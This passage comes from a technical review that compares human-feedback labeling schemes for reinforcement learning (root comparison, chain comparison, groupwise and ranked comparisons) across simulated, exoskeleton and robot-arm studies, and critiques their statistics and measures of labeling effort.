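A root series of four questions covers five segments, the same number as a single five-way ranking. The ranking labels all 10 pairs and the root series about half of them, so the ranking is the better choice if it takes less time than four two-way answers. A fair experiment would fix the answering time or the number of segments instead of the number of questions.

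The labels also came from a model that was given still images, which don't show speed or smoothness, and its mistakes may not resemble a person's. The prompt required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle, which would force a person to guess too. Katkuri and colleagues had to try various camera positions to find tasks the model could judge, and it did poorly with grasping.

The results add to the doubts about feedback efficiency as a measure. If extra labels were the main reason for root comparison's gains in simulation, a tenfold increase should have helped here. The large effect of choosing varied images better fits the other explanation, that root comparison helps by changing which behaviors are compared with each other, though three seeds on one task are weak evidence.

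### Comparing groups of behaviors

People can also judge several behaviors at once without ordering them. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that sorts recorded behaviors into a tree of clusters by similarity and displays it as a circular chart. The person selects two groups, watches their clips side by side, moves or removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better.

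The program pairs behaviors from one group with behaviors from the other, sampling as many pairs as the larger group has members so that every behavior appears at least once. Groups of five and three give five labels. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried using all 15 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck on mediocre behavior. Labels from group comparisons are less reliable than those from a ranking, because a person who prefers one group overall may not prefer each of its members to every member of the other.

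They first tested the method with simulated users on six tasks, including a hopper, a cheetah and a walker, with five runs each and 400 comparisons per run. Final reward was 69.34% higher than with pairs chosen by disagreement between reward models. The percentage is hard to interpret because it comes from a normalized scale with an arbitrary zero point. The simulated users also chose groups by their true rewards to imitate a person exploring the chart, which real people can do only approximately.

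In a more informative rerun with equal numbers of labels, pairs scored 0.58 on the normalized scale, groups chosen by disagreement scored about 0, and groups chosen by true reward scored 0.92. Groupwise answers were thus worse than pairwise ones unless the user chose the groups well. The advantage of groups chosen by true reward over pairs was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078).

The human study involved ten experts, each with at least a year of reinforcement learning experience. They taught a simulated hopper to move right, with height as the tiebreaker, once using the groupwise interface and once using ordinary pairwise comparisons. Every session had the same 21 minutes of judging, in seven rounds of three minutes, so the comparison between schemes relied less on guesswork about effort than is usual.

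In that time, the experts produced 86.7% more labels on average with the groupwise interface, and nine of the ten produced more. Judged by the true reward, 10.8% of the groupwise labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pairwise ones. Policies from the groupwise sessions earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those from the pairwise sessions, and seven of the ten experts got a better policy from the groupwise session. Because the sample was small, Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant.

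The speed advantage may depend on the task and the user. In three demonstrations of their own, Kompatscher and colleagues gave 601 labels in about 35 minutes to teach a cheetah to stand up (one every 3.5 seconds), 616 in 40 minutes to teach a walker the splits (one every 3.9 seconds), and 1,032 in 34 minutes to teach a hopper a double backflip (one every 2.0 seconds). Only the hopper's labels took less time than the 3 to 5 seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed for an ordinary pair.

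The experts rated the groupwise interface as more efficient and useful than the pairwise one, but harder to use. The expert who achieved the study's best policy with the groupwise interface still found the pairwise one quicker and less mentally demanding.

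## Experiments with people and with a physical robot

Hwang and colleagues tested the three schemes with 35 people, who taught the simulated cheetah to run as fast as it could. Five participants trained a policy and a reward model from scratch with 200 answers. The other 30 used 20 answers to fine-tune models that had already learned from a simulated teacher.

In the from-scratch group, root comparison earned 47.7% more reward than independent pairs, and the chain earned 38.6% more. Both also earned more reward than independent pairs in the fine-tuning group.

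These gains are far larger than those in simulation, where root comparison gained 7.1% and the chain 3.7% on the same task, with 200 answers from a teacher that made no mistakes. One might have expected smaller gains with people, because their mistakes create false inferred labels in a chain or a root series but not with independent pairs.

With only five people, the differences between the schemes could be due to chance. If one of the five policies trained with independent pairs had failed completely, the average for that scheme would have dropped by about a fifth, and the other schemes would have looked 25% better for that reason alone. The main paper reports ratios of average rewards but not the spread between participants. If the spread was similar to that of the simulated runs, each gain would have a standard error of 9 or 10 percentage points. Both gains over independent pairs would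 then be convincing, but the difference between root comparison and the chain would not. Root comparison's gain would be in doubt only if the spread were more than twice as large, which is possible when different people give the answers.

People may also have answered more accurately under the new schemes. A random clip usually differs more from the best clip than from another random one, so root comparison produces fewer close comparisons. This can't explain the chain's gain, because a chain compares two random clips, just as independent pairs do. Familiarity could have helped in both schemes, because people have already seen one of the clips in each question. Checking the answers against the true reward would show whether people made fewer mistakes with familiar clips, but the main paper does not report error rates.

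Participants gave the most weight to how far the cheetah moved. In clips of equal length, this is the same as judging speed, which a programmer could easily write into a reward function. The study therefore shows that people can replace the simulated teacher when the goal is simple and visible. It provides less evidence about tasks whose reward is hard to write down.

### Two hundred answers from one author

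Choi and colleagues compared independent pairs, SeqRank and ranked lists using human answers about stored recordings of a robot arm pressing a button from above. One author gave 200 answers under each scheme, with the ranked-list answers split evenly between two lists. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Score function | Independent pairs | SeqRank | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38.0 ± 8.9 | 40.9 ± 10.7 | 78.3 ± 6.6 |
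| Linear | 43.3 ± 25.7 | 74.1 ± 10.0 | 90.7 ± 7.6 |

Ranked lists did best with both score functions. SeqRank, probably in its chain form, beat independent pairs by 3 points with the exponential score and by 31 points with the linear score. If each average covers six runs, as in the paper's other tests, those leads are about 0.5 and 2.7 standard errors.

The spreads don't include variation between labelers, because there was only one. That labeler knew the task and the hypothesis, and could probably tell the schemes apart, since old clips keep reappearing with a ranked list. The three sets of answers may also differ because of practice or fatigue.

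Choi and colleagues cite this test as evidence that their method works with people even when preferences might not be transitive. But the test barely checks the intransitive case, because an expert judging a button press has little reason to give circular answers. It does show that ranked lists keep their advantage when a person gives the answers instead of a program.

### Satisfaction as a measure of stress

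According to slides by Hwang and colleagues, the cheetah study was meant to compare how stressful the schemes were. Afterward, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, where a higher score meant both more satisfaction and less stress. Root comparison averaged 3.93, the chain 3.00 and independent pairs 2.20. On their project page, Hwang and colleagues call root comparison "the least burdensome for real human users".

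A single rating is supposed to measure satisfaction with both the labeling and the result, but it can't separate them. Someone might be satisfied because the cheetah ran well, even if the labeling was tiring. Root comparison also produced the fastest cheetahs, so participants who saw the results may have been rating how well the cheetahs ran.

If every rating was a whole number, 35 ratings can't average 3.93, because the nearest possible averages are 3.91 and 3.94. For group sizes up to 35, only 15 or 30 ratings per scheme fit all three averages. Only five participants gave 200 answers, so at least two-thirds of the ratings must have come from people who gave 20. At 4 seconds per answer, 20 answers take 80 seconds, which is too short to learn much about fatigue.

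Hwang and colleagues compared the schemes in pairs with *t*-tests and report that every difference was significant, with an average *p*-value of 0.035. An average of *p*-values is not itself a test result, but if all three are below 0.05, this average means that at most one can be below 0.0167, the threshold after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. The order of the scores is plausible, but the evidence for the differences is weaker than "statistically significant for all cases" suggests.

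Shankar and colleagues measured burden more carefully in their study of ten adults with paralysis. Participants tried three ways of telling a robot their preferences, in an order that varied between people, and rated each on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire whose scales include mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration. Pairwise comparison scored worse on every scale than describing preferences in ordinary language. Describing them took an average of 6 minutes and 16 seconds.

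Even so, one participant's fatigue after the pairwise comparisons noticeably raised the group's effort and frustration scores for the next method. The same could have happened in the cheetah study, where the paired statistical tests imply that each person rated all three schemes. The main paper doesn't give the order in which people used them.

### Whether a familiar favorite helps

Participants in the cheetah study told Hwang and colleagues that it was convenient to compare new clips with their favorite. A person who already knows one clip can give more attention to the other. Memory is a less convincing explanation when both clips are on the screen, because the person can rewatch the favorite.

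Having a favorite can also bias a person's answers. Some people may stay loyal to it, while others may prefer whatever is new. In a root series, loyalty does less damage than a preference for novelty. In the earlier example with ten segments, if the person wrongly keeps segment 8 over segment 9 and then correctly prefers segment 10, the series yields 19 labels instead of 26, and only one is false. A preference for novelty can do much more harm because many false labels follow when a new segment is wrongly preferred to the favorite.

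In a chain, even a small bias toward the newer segment can add up. If each new segment seems slightly better than it is relative to the one before, the last of 101 segments ends up with 100 times that advantage over the first. This matters most when each segment has its own score. In a reward model with shared features, most of the bias would act as noise, because the order of sampling is unrelated to the robot's movements.

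People's standards can also change during a session. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) watched 12 people compare recordings of a robot arm moving cans into bins. One participant at first thought it essential that the robot not knock over a can, but changed his priorities after seeing that it could still pick up a fallen one. Others overlooked details or struggled to stay focused.

Such changes are a problem for inferred labels, which depend on the answers behind them following the same standard. In a chain, those answers usually come within a few questions of each other. In a root series, the final winner can outrank a segment that lost near the start, so the inferred label may combine an early standard with a late one.

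*FARPLS*, the labeling system that Lyu and colleagues built in response, begins with pairs that differ in many ways, to help people form their criteria. It also highlights unusual features of each clip and orders the pairs according to what the person already knows. In a test with 42 people who each judged 105 pairs, those using it answered more consistently than those using an ordinary interface, but took longer. This suggests that an answer's quality depends partly on how the program presents the clips, as well as on which two it chooses.

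### When a person has to feel each behavior

The argument about memory is stronger for exoskeletons, powered frames that people wear. A wearer can't try two gaits at the same time, so every comparison relies on memory.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked wearers of a leg exoskeleton whether they liked each gait more or less than the previous one. This is chain comparison, used four years before SeqRank. They chose it because users had difficulty remembering more than two trials at once. Their method, CoSpar, fits a statistical model that gives similar gaits similar scores, and uses the model to pick the next gait. It adds no inferred labels to the users' answers.

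Their simulations support comparing each gait with the previous one in a chain. Every version of the method had 150 trials, which produced 149 answers with the chain but only 75 when each comparison used two new gaits. The version with new pairs learned most slowly, which they attribute to its having the fewest answers.

Feedback efficiency does not measure this advantage. When most of the effort goes into trying behaviors, reusing each one nearly halves the effort per answer. Each extra answer is also a new human judgment, so it adds information that an inferred label cannot.

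In the human test, three people each tried 20 gaits with different step lengths. They also suggested changes, such as a slightly longer step. Afterward they ranked three gaits without knowing how the model had scored them, and all three rankings matched the model's.

The follow-up *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to six gait settings. Six people with no exoskeleton experience each tried 30 gaits, which gave at most 29 comparisons per person. They then compared the model's highest-rated gait with random ones, without being told that this stage had begun. They preferred that gait in 20 of 24 comparisons, although one person preferred it in only one of four. The study shows that a chain can work with few comparisons, but not that it works better than independent pairs, because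 no group used those.

*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) used longer chains. In its ankle study, six people tried 101 settings at each of three walking speeds, giving 100 comparisons per speed. They also rated each setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable.

Baek and colleagues made two design choices that address problems SeqRank leaves open. One was to repeat the first setting at the end of a second study, on elbow assistance. This closed the chain into a ring, so each setting served once as the newer option and once as the older one. If a person favors the newer option by a constant amount, this bias cancels out instead of building up along the chain.

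They also limited the weight of inferred comparisons. For example, if a person rated one setting acceptable and another unacceptable, the program inferred that the person preferred the first. Each rating could generate many such comparisons, but together they counted half as much as one direct answer. SeqRank gives every inferred label the same weight as a direct one.

Baek and colleagues asked people to answer again whenever a comparison contradicted their ratings, and kept only the final answers. This probably produced cleaner data, but readers can't tell from the final data how often people contradict themselves.

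Independent pairs are still practical with an exoskeleton. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), five people compared two newly chosen settings in each of 20 questions. To limit fatigue, participants rested for 5 minutes after every 15 minutes of walking. They later preferred the optimized setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a similar study, in which eight people each answered 12 questions about pairs of settings.

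None of these studies used root comparison. Its familiar favorite makes it convenient on a screen, but it would suit these studies poorly because a person has to feel each behavior. In a series of 101 gaits, an average of about 25 others would come between the first trial of the current favorite and the new challenger. The wearer would have to remember the favorite that long or walk with it again before each answer. Walking with it again would bring the number of trials back to about two per answer, the same as for independent pairs.

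### How long an answer takes

The time per answer varies greatly between tasks. Each figure in the table is the total session time divided by the number of answers, except in the first row, which gives the time per question that Christiano and colleagues reported.

| Study | What people compared | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 3–5 seconds |
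| Lyu and colleagues | full recordings of a robot moving cans | 26 seconds |
| Shankar and colleagues | recordings of a kitchen robot | 44 seconds |
| Liu and colleagues | hip assistance while walking | about 50 seconds |
| Tucker and colleagues | complete exoskeleton gaits | just under 2 minutes |

These figures show that the same number of answers can require very different amounts of work, but they can't be used to rank the schemes, because the tasks, devices and people all differed. Most of SeqRank's simulated manipulation tasks used 10,000 answers or more, which would take at least 72 hours at 26 seconds each, compared with at least 11 hours at 4 seconds.

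No published trial appears to have timed independent pairs, chains and root series on the same task. The trial of the groupwise interface comes closest, since it gave experts 21 minutes with each method. A familiar clip would save the most time if people watch clips one after the other and can skip the one they know. If both clips play side by side, a question with a familiar clip takes as long to watch as one with two new clips.

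### Placing a block with a real arm

Hwang and colleagues also tested the schemes on a physical robot arm, the UR-5, which had to move a block from a random starting position to a target. At each step, the policy chose one of eight directions and the arm moved a fixed distance that way. The policy trained for 20,000 steps in simulation, then for 3,000 steps on the real arm. They reset the reward model before the real-world stage, and each scheme received 800 answers.

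| Scheme | Success rate | True reward | Steps per episode | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 34.4% | 17.1 | 29.6 | 75.8% |
| Chain | 41.0% | 20.1 | 28.4 | 80.9% |
| Root | 50.5% | 25.9 | 27.9 | 84.9% |

Root comparison did best on every measure. Its success rate was 16.1 percentage points above that of independent pairs, and its reward model made 38% fewer errors. Even so, the arm failed in about half of its attempts.

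The main paper doesn't give the number of training runs, the number of test episodes or the spread of the results. With 100 test episodes per scheme, root comparison's lead in success would be about 2.3 standard errors and the chain's about 1. Those figures ignore differences between training runs, which were large in the simulated manipulation tasks. If each scheme had only one run, the differences in success could come from the training rather than the scheme. The main paper also omits the success rate before the real-world stage, so it's unclear how much any of the schemes improved the policy.

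The accuracy figures depend on which pairs Hwang and colleagues used to measure them. If each reward model was scored on its own labels, the test was easier for root comparison, because more of its pairs were inferred. A fair measurement would use the same new, randomly chosen pairs for all three models.

The small amount of real-world data may also have helped the new schemes. At about 29 steps per episode, 3,000 steps make only about 100 episodes. Independent pairs would draw 1,600 segments from these episodes, compared with 801 for a chain or a root series. If each segment lasted 10 steps, the 1,600 segments would contain 16,000 steps, more than five times the 3,000 available. Many segments would therefore overlap, and independent pairs would lose much of their usual advantage in variety.

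It is also unclear who gave the 800 answers. Since Hwang and colleagues report the true reward for this task, a program could have used it to answer the questions. In that case, the experiment tests whether the schemes work with a physical robot, but not with a person teaching it. If people answered, 800 answers per scheme would have taken about 53 minutes at 4 seconds each, or nearly 6 hours at the pace of the labelers who watched the can-moving robot.
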